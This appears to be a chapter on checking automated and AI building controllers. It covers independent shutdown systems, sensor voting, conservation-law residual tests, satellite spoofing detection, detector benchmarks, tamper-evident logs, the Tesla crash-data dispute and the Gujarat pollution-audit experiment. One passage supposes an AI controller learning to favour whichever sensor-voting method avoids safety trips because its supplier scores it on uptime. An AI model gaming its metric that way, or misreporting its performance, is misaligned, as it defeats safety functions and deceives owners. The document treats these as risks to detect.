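Good sensors cannot help if the controller that must act on their signal has failed. Lundteigen and Rausand use the example of a storage tank whose control system sets the filling rate. If that system wrongly opens the control valve, the tank can overflow, so a separate safety system has its own level sensor, logic and shutdown valve. Hauge and colleagues explain that when a plant needs more than one safety barrier, Norwegian petroleum regulations require the barriers to be sufficiently independent of one another.

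A building can use the same arrangement. Suppose an AI controller sets a boiler's water temperature. A separate cut-out with its own sensor turns off the burner if the water gets too hot, using a relay that the controller cannot operate. The controller may read the cut-out's status to determine why the boiler has stopped, but it must not be able to change the temperature limit or reset the cut-out. The cut-out at DeepMind's chiller plants used the same readings as the controller.

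Every part of the shutdown needs attention. For reliable parts that fail independently, the chance that the whole shutdown fails is roughly the sum for the sensors, the logic and the valve:

shutdown = sensors + logic + valve

Suppose the valve is as reliable as one of the sensors in the tank example, with a failure probability of 0.010, and the logic almost never fails. With one sensor, the shutdown's failure probability is 0.010 + 0.010 = 0.020. With three sensors under a two-of-three rule, it is 0.0013 + 0.010 = 0.011. The extra sensors cut the probability of a sensor failure almost eightfold, but they cut the shutdown's failure probability by less than half. The next improvement should be a second valve or more frequent tests of the existing one.

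### Keeping the vote away from the controller

If the controller computes the vote, all the sensors depend on one piece of software. Suppose three sensors show a tank at 93%, 92% and 71% full, and the pump should stop at 90%. The same three readings can give different results:

- Under a two-of-three rule, two readings are above 90%, so the pump stops.
- If the controller averages the readings, it gets 85%, and the pump keeps running.
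- If it rejects the 93% as a suspected fault and requires the other two to agree, the pump also keeps running.

Each of these methods has legitimate uses, and a report that gives only the result does not show which one the controller used. A fault in the calculation would affect all three sensors at once, so its β in the earlier formula is 1. An AI controller that can adjust how it combines the readings could also learn to favour whichever method avoids trips, if its supplier scores it on uninterrupted running.

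The changes at Taum Sauk show how easily software can undo redundancy, even without AI. The two probes were separate from the level sensors, and each reported to a different control computer. But those computers also ran the normal pumping, and staff could edit the voting rule like any other setting. FERC's investigators found no formal process for approving or testing such changes, and whoever made a change decided how much to test it.

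For a safety function, the vote should therefore run on a separate device that the controller cannot write to. The owner should also receive each of the three readings over a link that bypasses the controller, so that a dead or rejected sensor remains visible. Separate voting cannot protect against a controller that changes the physical conditions at every sensor, as the pumps did at Taum Sauk, so the choice of mounting matters even more.

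After every software change, staff should test the whole chain, from the sensor to the equipment that has to stop. The mistyped name that disconnected one of the Taum Sauk pumps from its probes dated from 16 September 2005 and went unnoticed for three months. Dipping the probes in a bucket of water for a minute with that pump running would have exposed the error.

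## Comparing reports with physical laws and with each other

Voting logic compares sensors that measure the same quantity. Most quantities in a plant are measured by only one sensor, but physical laws still connect the readings. Water that enters a tank either stays there or leaves, and the electricity entering a building equals what its circuits use plus what the wiring loses. A program can check these relations every few minutes with data the owner already has. The check only helps if someone sets it up beforehand. At Taum Sauk, the penstock gauge and the reservoir sensors differed by four feet, but investigators compared them only after the breach.

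### Forty missing kilowatts

In a residual test, a program predicts a reading from other readings and a conservation law, then subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. It divides the difference by the instruments' usual error and flags the result if it is large.

Suppose five submeters in an office building read 120, 95, 80, 65 and 52 kW, a total of 412. The wiring and transformers between them and the main meter lose about 8 kW. The main meter should therefore read 420 kW, but it reads 460:

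residual = 460 − (412 + 8) = 40 kW

Each submeter has a standard error of 1%, and the main meter has one of 0.5%, or 2.3 kW. If the errors are independent, the expected error of the whole comparison is:

√(1.20² + 0.95² + 0.80² + 0.65² + 0.52² + 2.3²) = 2.99 kW

40 ÷ 2.99 = 13.4

The gap is more than 13 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, a gap above three standard deviations occurs by chance about once in 370 tests, and one above 13 almost never does.

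The errors may not be independent, since five submeters of the same model could all read 1% low. The loss estimate could also be off by perhaps 3 kW. Allowing for both raises the expected error to 5.6 kW, but the gap is still seven times that.

The test shows that something is wrong, but not which meter is faulty or whether any meter is. How the gap changes over time gives better clues. A gap that stays at 40 kW day and night suggests a circuit without a submeter, such as one feeding a server room. A gap that rises and falls with one circuit's load suggests a scaling mistake on that circuit, such as a wrong transformer ratio. If the gap appears only in one of the controller's operating modes, the owner should find out what that mode switches on.

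How well a conservation law can check a report depends on the accuracy of the instruments on both sides of the balance. The chiller in the earlier example delivered 1,047 kW of cooling, and the controller reported 150 kW of electricity where the submeter showed 190. If all that electricity goes into the compressor, the water flowing to the cooling towers must carry away the heat the chiller removed plus the compressor's power, which is 1,197 kW by the controller's figure and 1,237 kW by the submeter's. With flow accurate to 2% and temperature differences to 3% on both water circuits, the expected error of this heat balance is about 58 kW. The 40 kW discrepancy was 13 standard deviations in the electrical test but is less than one here, so passing the heat balance would be almost no evidence that the controller's figure was right.

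### State estimation on a power grid

Grid operators apply the same idea to thousands of measurements at once. The power flowing along a line depends on the voltages at its two ends, so a complete set of voltages, including their timing relative to each other, determines every flow on the grid. State estimation is a calculation that finds the one set of voltages that best fits all the measurements. The best fit is the one with the smallest value of:

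J = sum of (residual ÷ expected error)²

A large J means that no set of voltages fits all the readings. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020), operators commonly compare J with a threshold from the chi-square distribution, which describes how large such a sum gets by chance when the errors follow a bell curve. The threshold depends on how many more measurements there are than unknowns.

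Suppose a direct-current line with a resistance of 1 ohm connects stations A and B, so the current in amps equals the voltage difference in volts. Each station has a voltmeter with a standard error of 1 volt, and the line has two ammeters, each with a standard error of 1 amp.

| Instrument | Reading | Best fit | Residual | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltmeter at A | 100 V | 100.8 V | −0.8 | 1.3 |
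| Voltmeter at B | 90 V | 89.2 V | +0.8 | 1.3 |
| Ammeter 1 | 14 A | 11.6 A | +2.4 | 3.1 |
| Ammeter 2 | 10 A | 11.6 A | −1.6 | 2.1 |

Squaring and adding the residuals gives:

J = 0.64 + 0.64 + 5.76 + 2.56 = 9.6

There are four measurements and two unknown voltages, so two measurements are spare. With two spares, J exceeds 9.2 by chance only 1% of the time, so the operator should suspect bad data when it does.

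The last column helps identify the faulty reading. The fit pulls the voltages towards every reading, including the wrong ones, so the residuals are smaller than the actual errors. Dividing each residual by its own expected size, instead of the instrument's error, corrects for this. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes the usual procedure. The program finds the largest normalised residual, removes that measurement if the residual exceeds a threshold, and repeats the fit until none does. It can also correct the measurement by subtracting its estimated error. With a threshold of 3, the program removes ammeter 1 here. The other three readings then agree exactly, since 100 − 90 = 10.

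This works only because the line has more instruments than the fit needs. With the voltmeters alone, the fit would be perfect whatever they read. Adding one ammeter would reveal a conflict, but all three normalised residuals would be the same size, so the program couldn't identify which instrument was wrong. Extra meters therefore help most where few other readings would contradict a mistake.

Coordinated false readings can pass a consistency test, so some readings have to come from outside the data path that the others share. In the office example, the utility reads the main meter itself, so its figure doesn't depend on the building's database. Someone can also write down the number on a submeter's display once a month and compare it with the database's value for that minute.

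### Stuxnet

The best-known case of operators' screens falsely showing normal conditions is Stuxnet, malicious software that came to light in June 2010. It targeted the plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges enriched uranium. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), an early version took over the monitoring system and kept the operator unaware of the attack. A consistency test that drew all its data from that monitoring system would have missed the attack too.

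The damage was harder to hide. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) reported in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. This was more breakage than the researchers expected, and it came during a long period of poor performance. But this type of centrifuge often broke anyway, so the losses alone could not establish the cause. The researchers called their assessment preliminary and said only that Stuxnet could have been responsible. By then, Iran's president had acknowledged that software had created problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges" (quoted in Institute for Science and International Security, 2010).

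A count of broken machines is a crude measurement, but it does not pass through the control system. Building owners can get a similar count from their repair invoices. If compressors keep failing early while the monthly report shows gentle, steady running, the report needs checking even if its numbers all agree.

### False positions at sea and in the air

Ships and aircraft find their position from satellite signals. In spoofing, a receiver accepts false signals and calculates a wrong position while appearing to work normally. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after its displayed position jumped, and the salvage took more than five weeks. The navigators saw the ship appear to move hundreds of miles south and set off in a new direction, according to Georgia Tech (2026). A jump of that size is physically impossible, so the crew had a sign that the position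 was false, but the jump didn't show them where the ship was. Mariners told the university's researchers that many ships no longer carry paper charts and that crews rarely practise navigating by the stars.

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, applied a residual test to the position, speed and course that large ships continuously broadcast. Their data covered more than 367,000 vessels worldwide between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They predicted each position by assuming that the ship had kept its speed and heading since the last report, which is reasonable over a few minutes because ships are heavy and turn slowly. They flagged a position if it was more than 5 km from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots (111 km/h) or lay on land. An episode counted only if at least 70% of the positions in half an hour were flagged.

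Raymaker and colleagues then looked for places where many ships had such episodes together. They found 31 zones and judge the evidence for spoofing strong in 22. Outside reports or known conflicts support the finding in 13 of these, but in the other nine the only evidence is the pattern of the tracks. There was no independent record of the ships' true positions. The check for false alarms is reassuring, though. In 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with reported spoofing, the method typically flagged fewer than 0.1% of vessels and never more than 1%.

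One zone was in the Red Sea near Port Sudan. In January 2025, months before the Antonia ran aground, ships there appeared to jump onto straight lines at the same latitude as the Antonia's false track, matching to the fifth decimal place. Anyone running the comparison at the time could have warned crews.

Comparing a ship's reports with those of its neighbours also helps to separate outside interference from a false report by the ship itself. The tanker Hyperion, which several governments placed under sanctions in 2025 for carrying Russian oil, broadcast positions on land near Vladivostok. Other ships on the same route at the same time showed nothing unusual, so Raymaker and colleagues conclude that the Hyperion was probably falsifying its own position. They estimate that between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels falsified their positions, depending on how strict the test is. Observers in port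 could see such a ship, but distant regulators and trackers relied on its broadcasts, much as a building's owner relies on the supplier's dashboard.

Because of the 5 km limit, the method misses small errors. Raymaker and colleagues chose the limit because ordinary faults can shift a position by hundreds of metres, and they describe their count as a lower bound. A ship whose reported position moved gradually by 2 km would pass, although an error of that size could easily put it on a reef.

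Aircraft have better protection. *Navigating Turbulence* (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, 2025) found that spoofing affected between 1,000 and 1,500 flights a day from about May 2024, falling to under 500 around September. Most passenger aircraft detected the false position and stopped using it. They also carry inertial sensors, which drift over time but don't share the satellite receiver's vulnerability to spoofing, because they track the aircraft's motion without any outside signal. Smaller aircraft may rely on satellite positions alone.

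Combining sources can also spread an error. Navigation computers blend satellite and inertial data into one estimate, and Felux and colleagues warn that an undetected false position can corrupt that estimate. Some equipment seems to need a restart to recover. Of 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea in summer 2024, 10% were still reporting severely reduced navigation performance when they reached the ocean. The FAA's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* says the effects can begin late and continue after the spoofing ends. According to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*, the guide lists clock shifts, conflicting positions and false terrain warnings as signs of interference, and advises pilots to cross-check against sources that don't use satellites.

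Felux and colleagues found the affected flights from the positions that aircraft broadcast. Most aircraft broadcast the satellite position without blending in inertial data, so the false jumps are easy to see. For the same reason, a plant's database should store the separate readings as well as any blended or smoothed figure.

### Detection rates on testbeds

Researchers stage attacks on small working plants to measure how well residual tests catch false readings and commands. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) describes the three most common datasets. SWaT has 51 variables from a water-treatment plant, recorded over seven normal days and four days with attacks. WADI has 123 variables from a connected water-distribution system, recorded over 14 normal days and two days with attacks. HAI comes from a system that combines a boiler, a turbine and water treatment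 with simulated power generation.

Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, in *GeCos Replacing Experts* (2025), present a program called GeCo that works out the physical relations from a plant's own records. For each reading, it tries many simple equations and keeps the one that best predicts the next value. For the level in one SWaT tank, it found:

next level = current level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

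This is the tank's water balance, which an engineer could have written by hand. The program then compares each new reading with its prediction. Wolsing and colleagues tested the program against five earlier detectors and added a fourth dataset, BATADAL, which has hourly readings from a town's water network.

| Dataset | Attacks | Attacks GeCo detected | GeCo's false alarms | Attacks the other five detected | False alarms from the other five |
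|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 36 | 86% | 4 | 44–86% | 14–182 |
| WADI | 14 | 79% | 0 | 36–64% | 2–8 |
| HAI | 50 | 90% | 8 | 16–88% | 4–51 |
| BATADAL | 14 | 100% | 0 | 14–100% | 1–865 |

On SWaT, GeCo also beat a set of expert-written rules, which caught 53% of the attacks with three false alarms. Writing such rules is hard. A group from Singapore's water agency spent months trying to derive a full model of SWaT and failed.

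An attack counts as detected if it set off an alarm at any point, even late or briefly. On WADI, GeCo detected 79% of the attacks but raised an alarm during only 32% of the time they lasted. Wolsing and colleagues also chose two of the alarm settings separately for each dataset, so results on a new plant will probably be somewhat worse. Encouragingly, GeCo caught all five attacks on a chemical process using its default settings, with no false alarms.

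There is less evidence on how long detection takes. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) reports that its detector caught 97.2% of attacks on a single point, after 12.3 seconds on average. It caught 91.7% of coordinated attacks on several points and took longer. Even detection within a few minutes would often be useful. Wolsing and colleagues mention a recent attack on a Texas water facility in which tanks overflowed for up to 45 minutes before anybody noticed.

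Papers can report very different results on the same data. Many use the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of attack time detected, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. *Causal Digital Twins* reports an F1 of 0.902 on WADI. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports 0.615, the best of the methods it compared. It attributes the low score partly to three of WADI's 15 attack periods, in which the false changes were smaller than the normal noise of the process. If that is right, detectors that learn only from normal data can't be expected to catch those attacks reliably, and the 0.902 is hard to explain by a better method alone.

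Different scoring rules may account for some of the gap. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which the ranking of detectors changed substantially with the metric and how the data were split. One common rule counts a whole attack as detected if the detector flagged any moment of it, which can greatly inflate the score. Results are also difficult to reproduce. One older detector was originally reported to catch every attack on WADI, but it caught 43% when Wolsing and colleagues reproduced the test. An owner should therefore give little weight to a supplier's F1 score and ask how many staged faults the detector caught on a comparable plant, how quickly, and with how many false alarms.

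### Slow drift

A sensor that drifts slowly may never produce a large residual. GeCo handles this with a running total, using a method known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

new total = old total + size of residual − allowance

The total never goes below zero. The allowance is slightly more than the normal residual, so the total stays near zero while the plant runs normally and climbs if the residuals stay even slightly above the allowance. Suppose a tank's level predictions are usually off by 1 mm, the allowance is 1.5 mm and the alarm sounds at a total of 30 mm. A fault that raises the typical residual to 3 mm adds 1.5 mm at each reading and sounds the alarm after 20 readings, although no single residual is large enough to stand out. On SWaT, this method caught a false level reading that rose by 1 mm a second.

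A fault that raises the typical residual only to 1.2 mm stays below the allowance, so the total never builds up. Suppose the level sensor drifts upward by 1 mm an hour. This is too small to detect from one second to the next, so the owner tries a water balance over a whole day, when the drift comes to 24 mm. But a day's inflow would raise the level by 10 metres if no water left the tank. With flow meters accurate to 0.5%, the inflow and outflow are each uncertain by 50 mm, and their difference by 71 mm, which is too much to reveal the drift. Waiting longer doesn't help if the flow meters' errors are constant, because their effect on the balance accumulates from day to day just as the drift does.

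A person can detect the sensor's drift by lowering a measuring tape into the tank. After a week the sensor is wrong by 168 mm, while the tape is accurate to perhaps 5 mm. Conservation laws are good at catching sudden changes, but catching slow drift takes an occasional comparison with an instrument that measures from a fixed reference.

### Models trained on the controller's own data

A model learned from a plant's records treats whatever was in those records as normal. If a flow meter has read 5% high since it was installed, the model learns a relation that includes the extra 5%, and the residual is zero. GeCo's equation for the SWaT tank may contain a small example. A litre entering the tank should raise the level as much as a litre leaving lowers it, so the two factors should be equal, but they are 0.192 and 0.197. The 2.6% difference might come from noise in the data or a slight disagreement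 between the two flow meters. A model that required equal factors would leave this difference as a residual to investigate, whereas the learned equation absorbs it.

Records made under one controller also cover only the conditions that controller chose. If it has always run the pumps slowly, the model has no data on high pump speeds, and a large residual on the first busy day may be the model's error.

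Normal behaviour also changes. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI. They set each detector's alarm limit to flag 1% of the normal readings from the training period. On SWaT's later test data, four of the five flagged about 80% of the normal readings, so many false alarms that an operator would soon ignore them. The fifth, GeCo, flagged 1.3%.

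The obvious remedy is to keep updating the definition of normal, but this can teach the detector to accept a fault. Shi and colleagues scored detectors by how often they rated an attack reading as more abnormal than a normal one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector's score on SWaT fell from 81.4% to 77.1% when the researchers recalculated normal behaviour every hour from a 12-hour window of recent data, because the window came to include part of an attack that lasted about ten hours. Pausing the updates while alarms were frequent raised the score to 80.2%.

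Updating selectively worked better. Across all 15 combinations of detector and dataset, the average was 75.1% without updates, 75.9% with updates on every recording (paused while alarms were frequent), and 80.9% when Shi and colleagues updated only on recordings where residuals were high most of the time. They selected those recordings after seeing them in full, which a live system can't do. The rule also worked poorly on short chemical batches, where updating helped in only 5 of the 17 recordings it selected.

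An owner can make a learned model harder to mislead by setting some of its parameters from sources other than the records, such as a tape measure for the tank's area or the manufacturer's drawings for the size of a pipe. Temporary loggers can check the main readings while the model is being trained. It also helps to keep the original model and run it on the same data after each update. If the original flags a discrepancy that the updated version doesn't, someone should find out whether the plant has changed or the new model has learned to treat a fault as normal.

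## Keeping records and designing audits

An owner needs the original model and the readings from before and after an update to find out whether the updated model has learned to treat a fault as normal. The outcome of many disputes about AI controllers depends on whether someone kept such records. CISA and its partners warn that a robust audit trail of an AI system's decisions may be hard to produce, even where regulations require one. They add that a system is hard to audit properly when nobody understands how its model reaches decisions.

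A useful log lets a stranger reconstruct a single decision long afterwards. Suppose a tenant complains in September that the office by the window was too hot at 2:05 p.m. on 3 July. An auditor would want entries like these.

| What to log | Example | What the auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Thermostat 23.3 °C, or 22.9 °C after correction | Distinguish a bad sensor from a bad decision |
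| Commands | Damper to open to 40% | See what the controller ordered |
| Physical response | Damper at 10%, from a position sensor | Notice that the damper has jammed |
| Reported figures | Hour counted as within limits | Recalculate the monthly percentage |
| Software version | Version 7.2, retrained on 2 July | Run the same decision again on a copy |
| Settings | Correction −0.4 °C, limits 21 to 23 °C | Tell warmer rooms from looser limits |
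| Overrides | Operator took manual control from 2:20 to 3:10 p.m., with the reason | Separate the controller's results from a person's |

Storage costs do not justify gaps in the records. At 50 measurements every five minutes, DeepMind's chiller controller would produce about 5.3 million readings a year, which take up only 84 megabytes at 16 bytes each. Saved copies of a model that retrains every day need more space, but nobody can reproduce an old decision without them.

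If a language model writes the monthly summary, the log should also include the software's own record of the points and tools it used.

The EU's AI Act requires logging for AI in critical infrastructure. An owner should have a lawyer confirm whether the requirement covers a particular plant and when it takes effect. It may well not cover an office building's heating, so it is safer to put the list above into the supplier's contract.

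### Custody and signatures

If only the supplier holds the log, an owner who suspects a misreport has to ask the supplier for the evidence. The owner should therefore get a copy of each day's log that day, before anyone knows which entries will matter.

A digital signature makes it possible to detect later changes to a file. Software first calculates a hash, a short string that depends on every character in the file, so changing one temperature from 22.6 to 21.6 produces a completely different hash. The signer combines the hash with a secret key to make the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether the file has changed since it was signed.

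Each day's file can also include the previous day's hash, so that anyone who alters an old file has to rewrite every later one. A supplier that holds both the log and the secret key could still do this and sign the whole series again. To guard against this, the supplier can send the owner each day's hash at midnight, since a rewritten log would no longer match the hashes the owner already has. Each hash is only 64 characters long under a common method.

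Signatures can't correct a reading that was wrong when it entered the log. If a thermostat on a cool wall reads half a degree low, signing its reading only preserves the error. Similarly, the published copy of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), from a case against Tesla, carries a Government Publishing Office attestation that the document "has not been altered since it was disseminated". The attestation covers the text of the order but doesn't show which of the parties quoted in it was right.

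Nuclear inspectors face a harder version of this problem when they use data from instruments that belong to the plant's operator. To authenticate a reading, they must establish that it came from the right instrument, that nobody changed it on the way, and that the instrument was measuring properly. If the plant's database signs the reading, the signature covers only what happens after the reading arrives there. If the instrument signs the reading itself, inside a sealed housing that shows whether anyone has opened it, the signature covers almost the whole route. Inspectors must still test the instrument against a reference that the operator does not control, because a sealed instrument can be badly calibrated or pointed at the wrong object.

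A building owner can have an independent technician compare a supplier's heat meter with a reference meter, seal the housing and temperature sensors, and record the seal numbers. At the next visit, intact seals and a second comparison provide much better evidence of the meter's accuracy than its signed data alone.

### Crash data that Tesla could not find

In a long dispute over a Tesla crash, the manufacturer held the decisive record but failed to produce it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. McGee pressed the accelerator, raising the speed to 62 mph (100 km/h), then dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and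 hit a parked Chevrolet, pushing it into Naibel Benavides Leon, who died, and Dillon Angulo, who was seriously injured.

After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packs its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company, which can use it to make a video of what the car's systems detected and ordered. Angulo and the Benavides estate began asking for the crash data and the video in May 2023. Tesla found camera footage and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It had searched its records for the car computer's identifier and the trip's identifier, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the file.

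The Florida Highway Patrol had kept the car's computers. The plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024, and their experts recovered the complete snapshot. The experts also discovered that the car had sent the snapshot to Tesla after the crash, so the company already had it.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately withholding the data and trying to destroy it. Tesla replied that it had searched diligently and had made a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. In an interview quoted in The Spokesman-Review, its lawyer said the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had acted on purpose. But she found that it had negligently failed to locate and produce the data, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' legal and expert costs related to the snapshot.

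Both sides found the recovered data useful. By the June 2025 order, the parties agreed that the car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet but had not warned McGee of them or applied its emergency brakes. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the company would never have hidden the data, because it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The $243 million award included $200 million in punitive damages. The claims concerned Autopilot's design and warnings, but the missing data also came up repeatedly at the trial. This was part of the reason Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, arguing that talk of a cover-up had inflamed the jury although the judge had found no cover-up. Judge Bloom let the verdict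 stand in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In July, three state attorneys general filed a brief asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

Tesla says it took a missing index entry to mean that the file had never arrived. Numbering the files would make this mistake less likely. If a building's controller numbers each log file and the receiving server confirms every number, staff who see file 4,810 followed by 4,812 know to look for 4,811. The owner can also test retrieval once a year by picking a past hour at random, asking the supplier for the complete log, and comparing it with the owner's copy. If the supplier takes three weeks to find a routine log, it is unlikely to be faster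 after an accident.

The dispute ended because a copy existed outside the company. That copy was available only because the police had kept the wreck's electronics, and the plaintiffs still needed experts to read it. A building owner can arrange in advance for an outside copy that can be read without the supplier's software.

A complete log also helps only if the people judging the system receive all of it. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, gave regulators an incomplete account of a collision in 2023. A signature authenticates only the records a company hands over, so reviewers can't use it to detect what the company left out. For serious incidents, the contract should require the full log for a fixed period, such as the hour before and the hour after, along with the supplier's description of events.

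### Auditors in Gujarat

Somebody still has to visit the building and compare the records with the equipment. In most audit markets, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose the client by reporting bad news. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how badly this arrangement distorted pollution audits in Gujarat, India, and tested an alternative.

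Since 1996, Gujarat has required yearly audits of plants with high pollution potential. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw its certificate for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements and making up the results.

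The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 plants of the relevant type around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
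- Engineering colleges carried out back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places in the plant. Auditors knew the percentage, but the visits were unannounced. Half took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

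The accuracy score averaged the differences for nine pollutants, each divided by that pollutant's normal spread. Honest differences partly cancel in this average because they go in both directions, but differences caused by habitual under-reporting do not.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. The table's first two rows are for suspended particles in chimney gas, and the other rows cover all the pollutants.

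| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings that auditors put within the limit, compared with back-checks | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average gap between auditors and back-checks, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, while back-checks put the figure at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit but the back-check readings did not, which rules out the innocent explanation that plants were cleaning their smoke just enough to comply. The back-checks also included more very low readings than the audits did, so some auditors had apparently made clean plants look dirtier than they were. Duflo and colleagues suggest that they did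 this because inventing an unremarkable figure cost less than taking a real measurement.

An owner with many buildings can look for the same pattern. If the supplier earns a bonus for 95% comfort compliance and most buildings report between 95 and 96%, those buildings are worth visiting early.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the back-checks found. Better auditors don't explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these 15 reported more violations under the new system than under the old one.

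Actual pollution also fell. A separate survey measured emissions at plants in both groups about six months after the last audits, and plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

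The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, so hardly any more readings met the legal limit than before. The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an accurate report. Similarly, an owner who improves audits may not reduce a supplier's small, routine misreports unless those also carry a penalty.

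About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit report in a given year. Some were exempt or had closed, but others chose to risk a penalty, and there are signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were among those that didn't submit. Plants in both groups also knew when auditors would visit, so they could run their pollution controls harder that day. Even an honest auditor would then record less pollution than the plant normally emitted.

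### Which part of the package worked

All four changes applied to the same plants, so the experiment shows their combined effect but not the effect of each one. Testing every combination would have taken 16 groups. With 473 plants, each group would have had about 30, and the estimated differences between groups would have been too uncertain to be useful.

The parts also depend on one another. An auditor who receives a higher fee but faces no back-checks can keep the extra money and still invent readings. Back-checks are weaker if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency continues to attract clients. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. An owner who adopts only the cheapest part therefore can't expect the Gujarat results.

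Some separate evidence, based on timing, suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate. Reported pollution under the new system declined during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when accuracy began to affect fees. There was no such jump under the old system. However, all auditors in the new system became eligible for the bonus at once, so something else that changed that January could have contributed.

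Arithmetic suggests that the bonus was not enough on its own. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travelling to a plant and taking the samples properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not doing so. Even an auditor who earned the top rate would have kept only:

52,500 − 26,000 = 26,500 rupees

An auditor who invented everything and received the lowest rate would have kept almost 35,000. On these averages, cheating still paid more for a single audit. Auditors probably also feared losing their place in the scheme or their certificate, which would explain why reports improved in the first year, before there was any bonus. Back-checks may have mattered too, since auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a back-check at one of their plants.

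The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system costs about $1,300 per plant and that the reduction in pollution is worth $7,300. They also caution that the results could fade over time, for instance if auditors and back-checkers began to collude. An owner can make collusion harder by changing the back-checking firm from time to time.

### How many buildings to check

An owner with hundreds of buildings can't audit them all every year. If a share p of the buildings misreport and the owner picks n of them at random, the chance of meeting at least one misreport is:

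1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of buildings misreport, each pick has a 95% chance of landing on one that reports accurately. The chance that all 59 picks land on accurate buildings is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one misreporting building, while 58 fall just short. If only 1% of buildings misreport, the owner needs 299 checks for the same confidence. Dividing 3 by the share of misreporting buildings gives close estimates of 60 and 300.

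The formula assumes a large fleet. In a fleet of 100 buildings with five misreporting, 45 checks are enough, because each building the owner rules out makes the next check more likely to find one that is misreporting.

An auditor can visit a misreporting building and miss the problem. If an audit catches four misreports out of five, the share of buildings where an audit would reveal misreporting drops from 5% to 4%, and the number of checks needed rises from 59 to 74. An auditor who only reads the supplier's dashboard might catch none, however many buildings they visit.

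Some buildings may also be misreporting even when the audits find nothing. If 59 careful audits come back clean, the owner can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the buildings misreport, but in a fleet of 1,000 that could still be dozens of buildings.

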